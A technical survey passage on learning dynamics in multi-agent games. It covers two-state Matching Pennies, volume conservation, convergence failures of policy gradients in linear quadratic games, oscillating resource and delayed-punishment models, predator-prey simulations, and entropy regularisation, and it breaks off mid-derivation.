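Geng and colleagues study a version of Matching Pennies with two states. In state 1, Row earns 1 if the choices match and Column earns 1 if they differ. In state 2, these roles are reversed. Row alone controls the state, switching it by playing heads and keeping it the same by playing tails.

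Let Row play heads with probability $p_1$ in state 1 and $p_2$ in state 2, and let Column do so with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. Write Δ for the value to Row of being in state 2 instead of state 1. Heads takes Row from state 1 to state 2 and tails does not, so the value of heads minus the value of tails in state 1 is

$$g_1 = (2q_1-1)+\gamma\Delta$$

In state 2, heads leads back to state 1, and the difference is $g_2 = (1-2q_2)-\gamma\Delta$. Column's two actions always lead to the same future, so Column's differences contain no $\gamma\Delta$ term. They are $1-2p_1$ in state 1 and $2p_2-1$ in state 2.

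If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are Row's expected rewards per round in the two states, solving the value equations gives

$$\Delta=\frac{r_2-r_1}{1-\gamma+\gamma(p_1+p_2)}$$

Suppose Row plays heads with probability 0.1 in both states, while Column does so with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. Row then earns 0.58 per round in state 1 and 0.74 in state 2. Judged by immediate reward, Row should play tails in state 1. But heads leads to the better state, and Row will stay there for about ten rounds. Whether this outweighs the immediate loss depends on γ:

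| Discount factor γ | Immediate difference | Future term γΔ | Total $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

At γ = 0.95, Row therefore learns to play heads more often in state 1. If Column's probability of heads in state 2 then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, Row's reward there drops to 0.58, the two states become equally good for Row, and the future term becomes zero. Row's learning in state 1 reverses, although neither agent has changed its policy in that state.

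Row's new policy in state 1 changes how long the environment stays in that state, which changes Δ and therefore Row's learning in both states. The new policy also changes which action is better for Column in state 1, and Column's response changes Row's rewards again.

The discount factor limits how strong this feedback can get. The future term is the difference in rewards, $r_2-r_1$, multiplied by at most γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 19 at γ = 0.95. The multiplier approaches this limit when Row almost never plays heads, because the environment then stays in the same state for a long time.

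### From closed loops to chaos

Geng and colleagues simulated this game without regularisation and compared the runs with their equations. The agents' learning rates were 0.01 for values and one ten-millionth for policies, which kept the two far apart, as the equations require.

At γ = 0, the two states don't interact, so the agents follow a closed loop in each one, as in ordinary Matching Pennies. In state 1, the product $p_1(1-p_1)q_1(1-q_1)$ stays constant. With γ above zero, the logarithm of this product changes at rate $(1-2p_1)\gamma\Delta$, and the corresponding logarithm for state 2 changes at rate $-(1-2p_2)\gamma\Delta$. The future term therefore moves the agents from one loop to another, outward at some times and inward at others.

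At γ = 0.5, the paths become more intricate, but the simulation still follows the prediction closely. At γ = 0.95, the simulated and predicted paths agree at first and then part. To see why, Geng and colleagues shifted the four starting probabilities by 0.001 and solved the equations again. The new paths soon separated from the original one. Since the equations contain no noise, this sensitivity belongs to the learning dynamics themselves, and sampling errors in a simulation only supply the small differences that it amplifies. The largest Lyapunov exponent stays near zero over much of the range of γ and turns positive at high values. (With an entropy penalty of strength 0.1, it is negative throughout.)

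The eigenvalue test would not detect this chaos, which appears only further from the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, where both agents play heads half the time in both states, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equal, and small deviations change their difference only to second order. The future term therefore drops out of the linear approximation, leaving eigenvalues of ±i/2 for each state at every discount factor.

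### Why no mixed equilibrium attracts

In one-shot games, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume because an agent's own policy does not affect the difference in value between its actions. In a responsive environment, that difference depends on the agent's own policy. Row's $g_1$ contains Δ, which varies with Row's own probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the cloud's volume can change.

The change turns out to follow a simple rule. Let S = 1 − γ + γ($p_1+p_2$), the denominator of Δ. Differentiating Δ gives

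$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial p_1}=-\frac{g_1}{S},\qquad \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial p_2}=\frac{g_2}{S}$$

In log-odds coordinates, the volume of a small cloud grows at a rate equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian. With the policy learning rate set to 1, that sum is

$$-\frac{\gamma}{S}\big[p_1(1-p_1)g_1+p_2(1-p_2)g_2\big]=-\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}$$

So the volume multiplied by S is constant. The cloud expands when Row shifts towards tails overall and contracts when Row shifts towards heads. Because S lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, the volume can change by a factor of at most 3 at γ = 0.5 and 39 at γ = 0.95. The volume therefore can't shrink to zero, as it would if every nearby path converged to the equilibrium.

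Geng and colleagues prove the general version. For any finite number of agents, states and actions, learning without regularisation conserves volume weighted by

$$w=\det(I-\gamma T)$$

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the current joint policy. In the two-state game, w equals (1 − γ)S. With K states, w lies between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$, so the same argument applies. No equilibrium in which every action has positive probability can attract all the paths that start near it. The theorem makes no assumption about the rewards, so it covers cooperative and mixed-motive games as well as zero-sum ones. It does assume continuous time and accurate values.

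Conserved volume allows chaos, but it also allows closed loops and lets agents settle on pure policies, which lie infinitely far away in log-odds. Geng and colleagues give an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any defection sends both agents to a state that gives no reward, from which they return with probability 0.05 per round. Without regularisation, agents who give enough weight to the future can sustain cooperation, but mutual defection remains an attractor, so the outcome depends on where they start.

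### Steering a shared system

Actions need not be a short list of options. A driver chooses a steering angle and a firm chooses how much to produce. Linear quadratic games are the standard test case for such problems, because one can calculate a single agent's optimal policy exactly. Several agents jointly steer a state vector x:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\sum_i B_iu_{i,t},\qquad u_{i,t}=-K_ix_t$$

The matrix A describes how the state evolves if nobody acts, and $B_i$ describes how agent i's action $u_i$ affects it. Each agent learns the entries of its matrix $K_i$, which sets how strongly it reacts to the state. It tries to minimise the expected total

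$$f_i=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(x_t^\top M_ix_t+u_{i,t}^\top N_iu_{i,t}\right)$$

where $M_i$ penalises states away from zero and $N_i$ penalises large actions. The agents are in conflict when their matrices differ, for example because one cares mostly about the first component of the state and the other about the second.

This cost has no discount factor, so the sum stays finite because the state decays under the joint policy, as determined by the matrix $\bar A=A-\sum_i B_iK_i$. If the state is a single number, $\bar A$ is a number ā, and each agent's cost contains the factor 1/(1 − ā²). That factor is 1.3 at ā = 0.5, 5.3 at ā = 0.9 and 50 at ā = 0.99. Feedback between the agents strengthens as disturbances take longer to die out, as it does with a discount factor close to 1.

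Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, examine what happens when all the agents follow their own cost gradients at once. The gradient for agent i is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial K_i}=2\left(N_iK_i-B_i^\top P_i\bar A\right)\Sigma$$

The matrix $P_i$ encodes agent i's future cost from each state, and Σ is the expected sum of $x_tx_t^\top$ over time. $\bar A$, $P_i$ and Σ all depend on every other agent's policy.

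They first prove that every stationary point in these games is a Nash equilibrium, provided the joint policy keeps the environment stable. Suppose all the gradients are zero. If the starting states vary in every direction, Σ is invertible, so the expression in brackets must be zero for each agent. With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i faces the ordinary single-agent control problem, where earlier work had shown that this condition guarantees a global optimum even though the cost is not convex. So every agent is playing a best response.

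This rules out a common failure of gradient methods, in which learning stops at a poor solution. But it also means that learning cannot stop unless the agents reach an equilibrium.

### How gradient learning misses the equilibrium

At an equilibrium, each agent is at the minimum of its own cost, so small changes by one agent alone only hurt that agent. The agents may still move away from it together. Take two agents with one parameter each. Let each agent's own gradient rise by 1 when it raises its own parameter by 1, and by 2 when the other agent does so. The matrix of these responses is

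$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. If the second agent lowers its parameter slightly, the first agent's best response is to raise its own by twice as much, and the second agent then overcorrects in turn. (Agents move against their gradients, so in this convention a negative eigenvalue repels, the reverse of the earlier test.)

A saddle is an equilibrium with both attracting and repelling directions. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the set of nearby starting points from which learning converges to a saddle has zero volume. Agents that start at random, even very close to the saddle, will almost surely not converge to it, and shrinking the step size further does not help.

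To find out how often this occurs, they generated games with two agents, a two-dimensional state and one control per agent, which gives four parameters in total. They fixed the first agent's costs, varied the second agent's costs and its influence on the state, and drew 1,000 random matrices A for each setting. They calculated a Nash equilibrium and its eigenvalues for every game. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium was a saddle in 0% to 25% of games.

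The upper figure comes from the worst setting, so it should not be read as a rate for linear quadratic games in general. The paper is also inconsistent about the lower end. It reports at least 5% for every tested setting in which the second agent directly affects only one component of the state, but no cases across a range of settings that includes one of these.

In one example game, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. At the step size of 0.05 that Mazumdar and colleagues used, a deviation along the first direction shrinks by more than half at every learning step. A deviation along the third grows by about 1% per learning step and doubles in roughly 66 steps. This growth doesn't come simply from an unstable environment, because the state would eventually shrink by about 38% per time step if neither agent acted.

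The agents drifted away from the equilibrium and settled into a limit cycle, and runs from different starting points ended up in the same cycle. The loops in Matching Pennies do not attract nearby paths in this way. The difference comes from the curvature of each agent's own cost function. The four eigenvalues add up to 12.6, so a small region of joint policies near this equilibrium loses volume even as it stretches in two directions. No conservation law like the one above prevents the paths from bunching together.

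Averaging the policies did not recover the equilibrium either, although it does in zero-sum matrix games. A second game has eigenvalues of 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i, so the agents spiral away from the equilibrium slowly instead of moving straight out. This game also ended in a limit cycle.

### When the joint policy destabilises the environment

In a linear quadratic game, the agents' costs are finite only if every eigenvalue of $\bar A$ has absolute value below 1. Otherwise the state keeps growing, or at best never decays to zero.

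Two policies that each work alone can have this effect together. Suppose the state is a single number that grows by 20% per step if neither agent acts, so A = 1.2, and both agents have B = 1. If one agent uses K = 1.2 and the other does nothing, the state returns to zero in one step. If both use K = 1.2, each corrects the full error, so ā = 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, and the state flips sign and grows in magnitude by 20% at every step.

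With the costs above, each agent's cost rises towards infinity as the joint policy approaches the edge of the stable region. The gradients therefore point back into the region, but too large a step can still leave it. In zero-sum games, this safeguard can fail because one agent tries to raise the cost and may gain by driving the state to infinity. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) shows that the two agents' contributions to the cost can also cancel, so the cost stays finite even though the state does not settle. A training script that monitors only the cost could then miss the failure. The paper's method requires both agents to choose stabilising policies.

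*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) separates environmental collapse from cycling policies in experiments on a simulated market. Several firms choose how much to produce, and the price moves gradually towards the level that total output implies. Each firm acts as if it had no competitors. It fits a simple model of the price to its recent data, calculates the best policy for that model, and follows it for a while, with some random variation, before updating again.

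In one configuration, two firms could choose some joint policies that destabilised the price and others that did not. The price exploded in 52% of 200 runs, and the firms converged to the equilibrium in the other 48%. In another configuration, four firms faced tight limits on how strongly they could react to the price, so no joint policy could destabilise it. No run exploded, but the limits did not stop the learning from cycling. In every run, the firms alternated between two joint policies, each of which was the best response to the other.

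### Which linear quadratic games converge

For zero-sum linear quadratic games, the outlook is much better. The effects of the agents on each other's gradients are equal and opposite, so the earlier two-parameter example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 1 ± 2i. The cross effects cancel, so the agents spiral inwards, as in the earlier game with payoffs xy − cx²/2 and −xy − cy²/2. As Mazumdar and colleagues point out, a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game cannot be one of these repelling saddles.

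The global convergence proofs go further, but they change how the agents learn. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* uses nested updates with a projection step that keeps policies inside an allowed set. Bu and colleagues remove the projection and let either agent lead. The follower optimises against the leader's current policy, and then the leader takes a step. If the leader uses the natural gradient, which here means the gradient above without the factor Σ, the pair converges to equilibrium from any suitable stabilising start. This arrangement largely restores the fixed target that agents lose when they learn simultaneously, so the proof does not apply to agents that all update at once.

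General-sum games have no such cancellation, and convergence depends on further conditions, such as a finite horizon. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) cites a proof that natural policy gradient converges globally to a Nash equilibrium in finite-horizon general-sum linear quadratic games with any number of agents. The state cannot grow forever in such a game, so the cost is finite under every policy. This result doesn't contradict the counterexamples of Mazumdar and colleagues, which have an infinite horizon.

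Weaker coupling between the agents also helps. In *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games* (2025), which treats a continuum of agents linked through aggregates of their behaviour, policy gradient methods converge at a linear rate, meaning that the error falls by a constant factor per step. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses simultaneous gradient descent by agents that each base their policy only on their own state, whereas the theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues assumes that every agent reacts to the full state. Restricting what agents can observe has a drawback, though. *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (2023) proves that gradient descent in decoupled games of this kind reaches a stationary point, but shows that this point is not guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium.

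For infinite horizons, recent convergence proofs mostly rely on a contraction. If all the agents switch to their best responses and this always multiplies their distance from equilibrium by at most a fixed factor ζ < 1, then repeated switching converges. Chu and colleagues show that the same condition is enough for convergence when firms don't know their competitors exist, provided every allowed joint policy also keeps the price stable and some technical conditions hold. A firm cannot learn the true market model, but the model it fits includes the competitors' average reactions, so the firm computes an approximate best response to them.

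In simulations with two firms, Chu and colleagues estimated ζ at between 0.53 and 0.58, and the firms converged at close to the predicted rate. Their error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so halving it took about 16 times as many steps. Numerical analysis also found only one equilibrium in the failed market with four firms, but a unique equilibrium does not ensure stability if agents overreact to each other. Near this equilibrium, small deviations eventually grew by about 12% with each round of best responses.

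A contraction is easier to assume than to check. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) proves convergence at a geometric rate, but only for agents that start in a region where the contraction holds. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) gives a computable condition for agents that update in turn, but the formula uses the agents' costs at the equilibrium, so one must find the equilibrium before checking whether learning would reach it. Chu and colleagues give conditions that depend only on the model's parameters, but for their market model, not for linear-quadratic games in general.

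Policies can fail to settle even when they are computed exactly. In *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025) work backwards from a final round, calculating the equilibrium policies for each earlier round. For a single agent, this calculation always approaches the optimal infinite-horizon policy under standard assumptions. With several agents, it settled in every random game they tried with a one-dimensional state, but less often as the dimension grew. In the games where it didn't settle, the policies repeated in a cycle or wandered within bounds.

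Salizzoni and colleagues prove that if the policies form an exact cycle, playing them in sequence is a Nash equilibrium and keeps the environment stable over the whole cycle. However, individual policies in the cycle can be unstable on their own. In one game with four agents and a cycle of five joint policies, using one of the five continually would make the state grow about 3.2-fold per step.

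## Why do shared resources and delayed responses produce oscillation?

A fish stock or a pasture changes gradually, so agents that respond to its current level are responding to what agents did over many earlier rounds. This lag can cause oscillation even if every agent cares only about its current payoff (γ = 0) and there is no feedback through discounted future rewards.

### A resource that depends on its users

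The standard model is one that Joshua Weitz and colleagues published in 2016. A large population shares a resource whose level n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). A share x of the population cooperates by consuming little, and the rest defect by consuming a lot. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, use it in this form:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,g(x,n),\qquad \frac{dn}{dt}=n(1-n)\big[\rho_+x-\rho_-(1-x)\big]$$

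Cooperators restore the resource at rate $\rho_+$, defectors deplete it at rate $\rho_-$, and $g$ is the payoff advantage of cooperating. The equation for $x$ is the earlier learning equation applied to two actions, so $x$ can also stand for the probability that each agent cooperates.

Payoffs depend on the state of the resource. When it is abundant, the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting pays $f_C$ more against a cooperator and $f_D$ more against a defector. When it is depleted, cooperating pays $s_C$ more against a cooperator and $s_D$ more against a defector, though either number may be negative. Between these extremes, the payoffs mix in proportion to n:

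$$g(x,n)=(1-n)\big[s_Cx+s_D(1-x)\big]-n\big[f_Cx+f_D(1-x)\big]$$

The resource holds steady when the share of cooperators is $x^*=\rho_-/(\rho_++\rho_-)$, which is one half if the two rates are equal.

### One turn of the oscillating tragedy

*Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with equal rates of 1 and $s_C=3$, $s_D=0.2$, $f_C=0.5$ and $f_D=1$. With these values, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting at resource levels below about 0.17 when almost everyone defects, and below about 0.86 when almost everyone cooperates.

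Suppose the resource is nearly gone and almost everyone defects. Cooperation is now the better choice, so cooperators spread, but the resource keeps shrinking until they make up half the population, and then it recovers. Cooperation remains the better choice until the level reaches about 0.86, when defectors start to spread. The resource still grows while cooperators are in the majority. Once defectors are the majority, it declines, and defection remains the better choice until the level falls to about 0.17.

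This is the oscillating tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's original 1968 version, people overuse a shared resource because doing so makes sense for each of them, and they ruin it permanently. In the example, each cycle brings the system closer to four extreme states, in which the resource is either depleted or abundant and almost all agents either cooperate or defect. The system also stays longer near each state, as learners do in Shapley's game.

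A finite population cannot oscillate forever. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated 10,000 individuals and found that random fluctuations eventually drove the system to the boundary, where it stayed. If the cooperators are the ones to die out, the resource collapses permanently.

### Sustained, oscillating or collapsed

Vahmian and Paarporn restate the conditions from the original work. They assume that a more abundant resource always makes defecting more attractive.

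| Condition | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| $s_D>0$ and $-\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}s_D<s_C<\frac{f_C}{f_D}s_D$ | The resource settles at a positive level |
| $s_D>0$ and $s_C=\frac{f_C}{f_D}s_D$ | Behaviour and resource follow closed loops |
| $s_D>0$ and $s_C>\frac{f_C}{f_D}s_D$ | Oscillation approaches the extremes |
| Anything else | The resource collapses |

Whether the system settles or oscillates depends on which of two resource levels is higher. When almost everyone defects, cooperating is the better choice if the resource is below $s_D/(s_D+f_D)$. When almost everyone cooperates, that threshold is $s_C/(s_C+f_C)$. Oscillation grows when the second threshold is higher, because whichever behaviour is common then remains the better choice for too long. Swapping $s_C$ and $s_D$ in the example reverses the order. Cooperation then becomes the better choice once the resource falls below 0.75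 when defectors dominate, and defection does once it rises above 0.29 when cooperators dominate, so each correction starts early and the system settles. The equilibrium is the same in both versions, with half the agents cooperating and the resource at 0.68.

The Jacobian at this equilibrium resembles the one for Matching Pennies, with the resource in the role of the second agent. More cooperation raises the resource, and more resource lowers cooperation, so the off-diagonal entries have opposite signs and the system rotates around the equilibrium. One diagonal entry is zero because the resource has no direct effect on its own growth at the equilibrium. The other is positive if cooperating becomes more attractive as more agents cooperate. In the original example, the eigenvalues are 0.15 ± 0.48i, so a small deviation completes a cycle in about 13 time units and grows 7.5-fold over that time.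 Changing the speed of the resource dynamics changes the cycle length but not the sign of the nonzero diagonal entry, so it cannot stabilise the equilibrium in this model.

Other users of the resource can make collapse more likely. Vahmian and Paarporn add several "greedy" populations whose members all end up defecting. If their combined depletion rate E exceeds $\rho_+$, the resource collapses whatever the original population does. If E is smaller, the original population can still sustain the resource, but under stricter conditions. With $\rho_+=\rho_-=1$, increasing E from 0 to 0.6 raises the required share of cooperators from 50% to 80% and the lower limit on $s_C$ from $-s_D$ to $-0.25s_D$.

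They then give each greedy population a leader who chooses its depletion rate and receives a payoff equal to that rate times the resulting resource level. Exactly one equilibrium preserves the resource and has all leaders choosing the same rate. Its resource level falls as the number of populations grows, although in some cases it never reaches zero. The game also has equilibria in which the resource is gone and no leader acting alone could restore it by cutting consumption.

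### When the oscillation stops growing or dies out

Gong and colleagues prove that the basic model never has a limit cycle, but it can have one when agents sometimes switch behaviour at random. Biologists call this switching mutation, and it resembles exploration in reinforcement learning. Mutation at rate m adds the term m(1 − 2x) to the equation for x, which pulls x towards an even split.

In the example, the randomness added by mutation lowers the real part of the eigenvalues from 0.154 to 0.154 − m. Below the threshold of m ≈ 0.154, the equilibrium still repels nearby paths, but mutation keeps either type from disappearing and so pushes paths away from the extremes. The paths settle into a limit cycle between the equilibrium and the extremes. In simulations, this cycle was wide at m = 0.005 and tiny at m = 0.154. Above the threshold, the equilibrium is stable, and with enough mutation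 almost every path converges to it.

Fast resource renewal can also damp oscillation if agents draw on local resources. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2025) simulated 160,000 individuals on a square grid. Each used the resource at its own site and the four neighbouring ones, and chose between cooperating and defecting by comparing immediate payoffs. In runs where cooperators restored the resource twice as fast as defectors depleted it, the oscillation persisted when the resource responded to behaviour at a rate of 0.005. It died out after several turns at a rate of 0.016, and sooner at 0.04.

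The averages settled because different parts of the grid fell out of step. Clusters of cooperators moved towards poor sites and restored them, while clusters of defectors moved towards rich sites and used them up. Local turnover continued, but gains in one area offset losses in another. This effect requires a large enough grid. A version without fixed neighbours also reached equilibrium for some settings, but only with faster renewal.

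Lin and Weitz also found support for this explanation in grid simulations. They varied how quickly the resource spread between sites and saw persistent oscillation only when it spread instantly, which keeps the whole grid synchronised.

*Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) removes the oscillation in another way. In its model, the population grows towards a maximum size, and all payoff differences shrink to zero as it gets there. Because the population only grows, the system can't return to an earlier state, so it can't have periodic orbits. Behaviour eventually freezes, and the resource recovers or collapses depending on how many agents are cooperating by then, so the starting conditions can decide the outcome. This result depends heavily on the assumption that payoff differences vanish in a full population.

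### A delayed response

The lag may also lie in how an institution responds to the agents. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which a share x engages in behaviour that an institution punishes. The institution acts on information that is D time units old:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\big[a-C\,p(x(t-D))\big],\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_c)}}$$

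The behaviour has a net benefit of a before punishment, and punishment reduces the payoff by C. The probability of punishment, p, rises from near 0 to near 1 around the threshold $x_c$, and k sets how sharply it rises. At the equilibrium share x*, the expected punishment equals the benefit, so p(x*) = a/C.

Near the equilibrium, a small deviation u follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-b\,u(t-D),\qquad b=k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac{a}{C}\right)$$

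Without a delay, u decays exponentially. To find the delay at which it stops decaying, suppose that u = cos(ωt), a steady oscillation. Its rate of change is −ω cos(ωt − π/2), which matches the right-hand side if ω = b and bD = π/2. The critical delay is therefore

$$D_c=\frac{\pi}{2\,k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac{a}{C}\right)}$$

At this delay, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest as the population reaches the equilibrium and pushes the population past that point. The closed loops of the resource model have the same lag near the equilibrium, because the resource grows fastest when cooperation peaks and reaches its own peak a quarter of a cycle later.

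For k = 10, a = 1, C = 2 and x* = 0.5, b is 1.25 and the critical delay is about 1.26 time units. The oscillation that starts at that delay has a period of about 5 time units, four times the delay. With a sharper response, oscillation starts at a shorter delay. At k = 20, the critical delay is 0.63.

Itkin proves that for every response curve of this shape, the oscillation starts small as the delay passes the critical value and grows gradually from there. Numerical solutions of the equation confirm the threshold. The result does not extend to every system with a delay, since Itkin cites earlier work on a class of discrete models in which delay never destabilises the equilibrium.

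### Simulating 240 agents

Itkin then tested the mechanism in a simulation of 240 agents on a network of six communities. In each step, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. More radical choices paid more but raised an alarm, and the probability of punishment depended on the alarm level some steps earlier. (These steps do not correspond to the time units of the equation, so its critical delay does not predict the threshold in the simulation.)

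Some runs used "fixed" agents, which drew their actions from the same probabilities whatever the alarm. Others used "reactive" agents, which followed a simple threshold rule and had no memory. The remaining runs used tabular Q-learners, which observed the delayed alarm, their neighbours' influence, whether they had recently been punished and whether they linked different communities. Itkin ran each combination of agent type and delay 50 times and reported the share of runs that ended in "runaway":

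| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run is classed as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40% at some point in its second half. The average share over that half never exceeded 30%, so these were large but bounded oscillations, and the name is misleading. The percentage of runs classed as runaway depends on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, it falls from 100% with a cut-off of 30% to 64% with a cut-off of 50%, although the ranking of the three agent types stays the same.

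### Does learning amplify or buffer the instability?

Itkin concludes that learning reduces the effect of delay. A reactive agent turns radical whenever the alarm is low, even if the alarm is out of date and punishment is about to follow. A Q-learner's value estimates reflect past punishments, so it turns radical less often when the alarm is low. At every positive delay in the table, fewer Q-learning runs than reactive runs ended in runaway.

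But at zero delay, all the reactive runs were stable, compared with only about 42% of the Q-learning runs. Most of the other Q-learning runs oscillated without reaching the runaway cut-off. Q-learners are also less stable at every delay than agents that ignore the alarm. So in this simulation, learning adds some instability of its own but makes agents less sensitive to delay than the threshold rule does.

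The experiment doesn't establish that memory is the reason, because the Q-learners also chose a random action 8% of the time, and Itkin notes that such exploration can damp oscillations. A cleaner test would remove their memory and leave everything else unchanged. Itkin also tried replacing the fixed regulator with a Q-learning one that saw the same delayed information. Oscillation rose from 32% to 40% of runs. Runaway fell from 32% to 20%, but with 50 runs per condition, that drop could be due to chance.

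### Is the world oscillating, or are the policies?

The reactive agents follow a fixed policy throughout a run, although their actions change as the alarm rises and falls. With these agents, it is therefore the simulated world that oscillates, and methods that stabilise learning could not remove the oscillation. A shorter delay or a more gradual institutional response might remove it.

The cause of the Q-learners' oscillation is less clear. Itkin infers that their values settled within 100 to 200 steps, because the average radical share and its spread barely changed between the last two windows of 100 steps. Settled policies that respond to a changing alarm would produce this pattern, but so could policies that cycle steadily. One test is to freeze the policies and continue the simulation. If the oscillation continues, the environment can sustain it without learning. The policies may still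 have been cycling during training, which could be checked separately by recording their action probabilities in a fixed set of states.

The same problem arises in simulations of predators and prey, where populations can cycle without any learning. The classical Lotka-Volterra equations for prey numbers u and predator numbers v are

$$\frac{du}{dt}=u(c_1-c_2v),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=v(c_3u-c_4)$$

with positive constants $c_1$ to $c_4$. Plentiful prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey and eventually starve. The resulting paths are closed loops, as in Matching Pennies, even though no individual ever changes its behaviour.

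*Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven, 2026) describes simulated sheep and wolf populations that oscillate even though the animals' policies are frozen. The animals steer with recurrent neural networks, which the researchers optimised with an evolutionary algorithm and then froze. They then tuned twelve ecological parameters, such as how much energy sheep get from grass and how much an animal needs to reproduce. With the tuned parameters, both populations oscillated throughout runs of 15,000 steps, whereas randomly chosen parameters did not produce sustained, coupled oscillations.

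Animals controlled by networks with random weights produced even smoother oscillations after tuning, though their populations came close to the simulation's size limit, and the sheep needed grass across the whole arena. So populations can cycle even when the animals are unskilled. But the tuning explicitly rewarded oscillation, so the experiment doesn't show how often cycles would arise without that reward.

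There is less evidence on oscillation for deep reinforcement learning in common-pool resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to search for rules that allocate resources among overlapping local pools, focusing on cooperation, sustainability and inequality. The closest evidence comes from simpler learners in the minority game, where agents repeatedly choose between two options and those on the less crowded side win. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that early versions had large, persistent fluctuations, which they attribute to agents seeing only their own past actions. In a later version, Q-learners saw how many agents had chosen each option in the previous round. With moderate exploration,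 most settled into stable preferences and the group shared the resource well. With too much exploration, they did worse than if they had chosen at random.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that learning by predators tends to stabilise predator-prey populations, while learning by prey often makes them oscillate and sometimes collapse. They cite four studies from 2015 to 2021. One of these, *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System* (2019), directly compares predator learning, prey learning and joint learning, but its results come from single runs, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

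The review also describes a spatial model of three species that prey on each other in a circle, like Rock-Paper-Scissors. Without learning, the populations oscillate, and high mobility drives species to extinction. When each species used a shared Q-table to decide where to move, extinction became rare and the population swings shrank, because individuals learned to flee predators and stay near prey.

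*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) shows how ecological feedback and changes in behaviour can overlap. In this simulation, the rewards that guide the animals evolve over generations. The populations rose and fell irregularly, with a period of about a million steps. That is roughly 50 generations for the prey and 5 for the predators, long enough for behaviour to evolve within a single population cycle. The effects of ecological feedback and changing behaviour therefore cannot be separated using the population curves alone.

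*Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem on Large-scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared random policies with trained ones. Under random policies, the populations cycled irregularly. After training, they followed regular cycles or settled at a steady level, so learning changed the oscillation but was not needed to start it.

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained predators with deep Q-learning in a world that could hold up to a million agents. The predator and prey populations went through cycles resembling the Lotka-Volterra pattern. The predators learned while both populations bred and died, so these cycles do not show that the policies themselves were oscillating.

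## How does a penalty on sharply peaked policies stop the cycling?

In Matching Pennies, which of Row's actions is better depends only on Column's policy. Row therefore doesn't slow down as it moves further towards one action, and the two policies circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Entropy regularisation slows each agent as its policy becomes more peaked. It gives the agent a bonus for spreading its probability over its actions, which amounts to a penalty on sharply peaked policies.

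The bonus is η times the entropy of the policy,

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

where η is the regularisation strength. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 when one action has probability 0.9, and 0 for a pure policy.

Unlike the entropy regulariser in follow-the-regularised-leader, this bonus is part of the payoff itself.

### From the bonus to a damped equation

Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the bonus raises the value of action a by −η ln π(a). An action with probability 0.01 gains 4.6η and one with probability 0.9 gains only 0.1η. With the policy learning rate set to 1, the learning equation becomes

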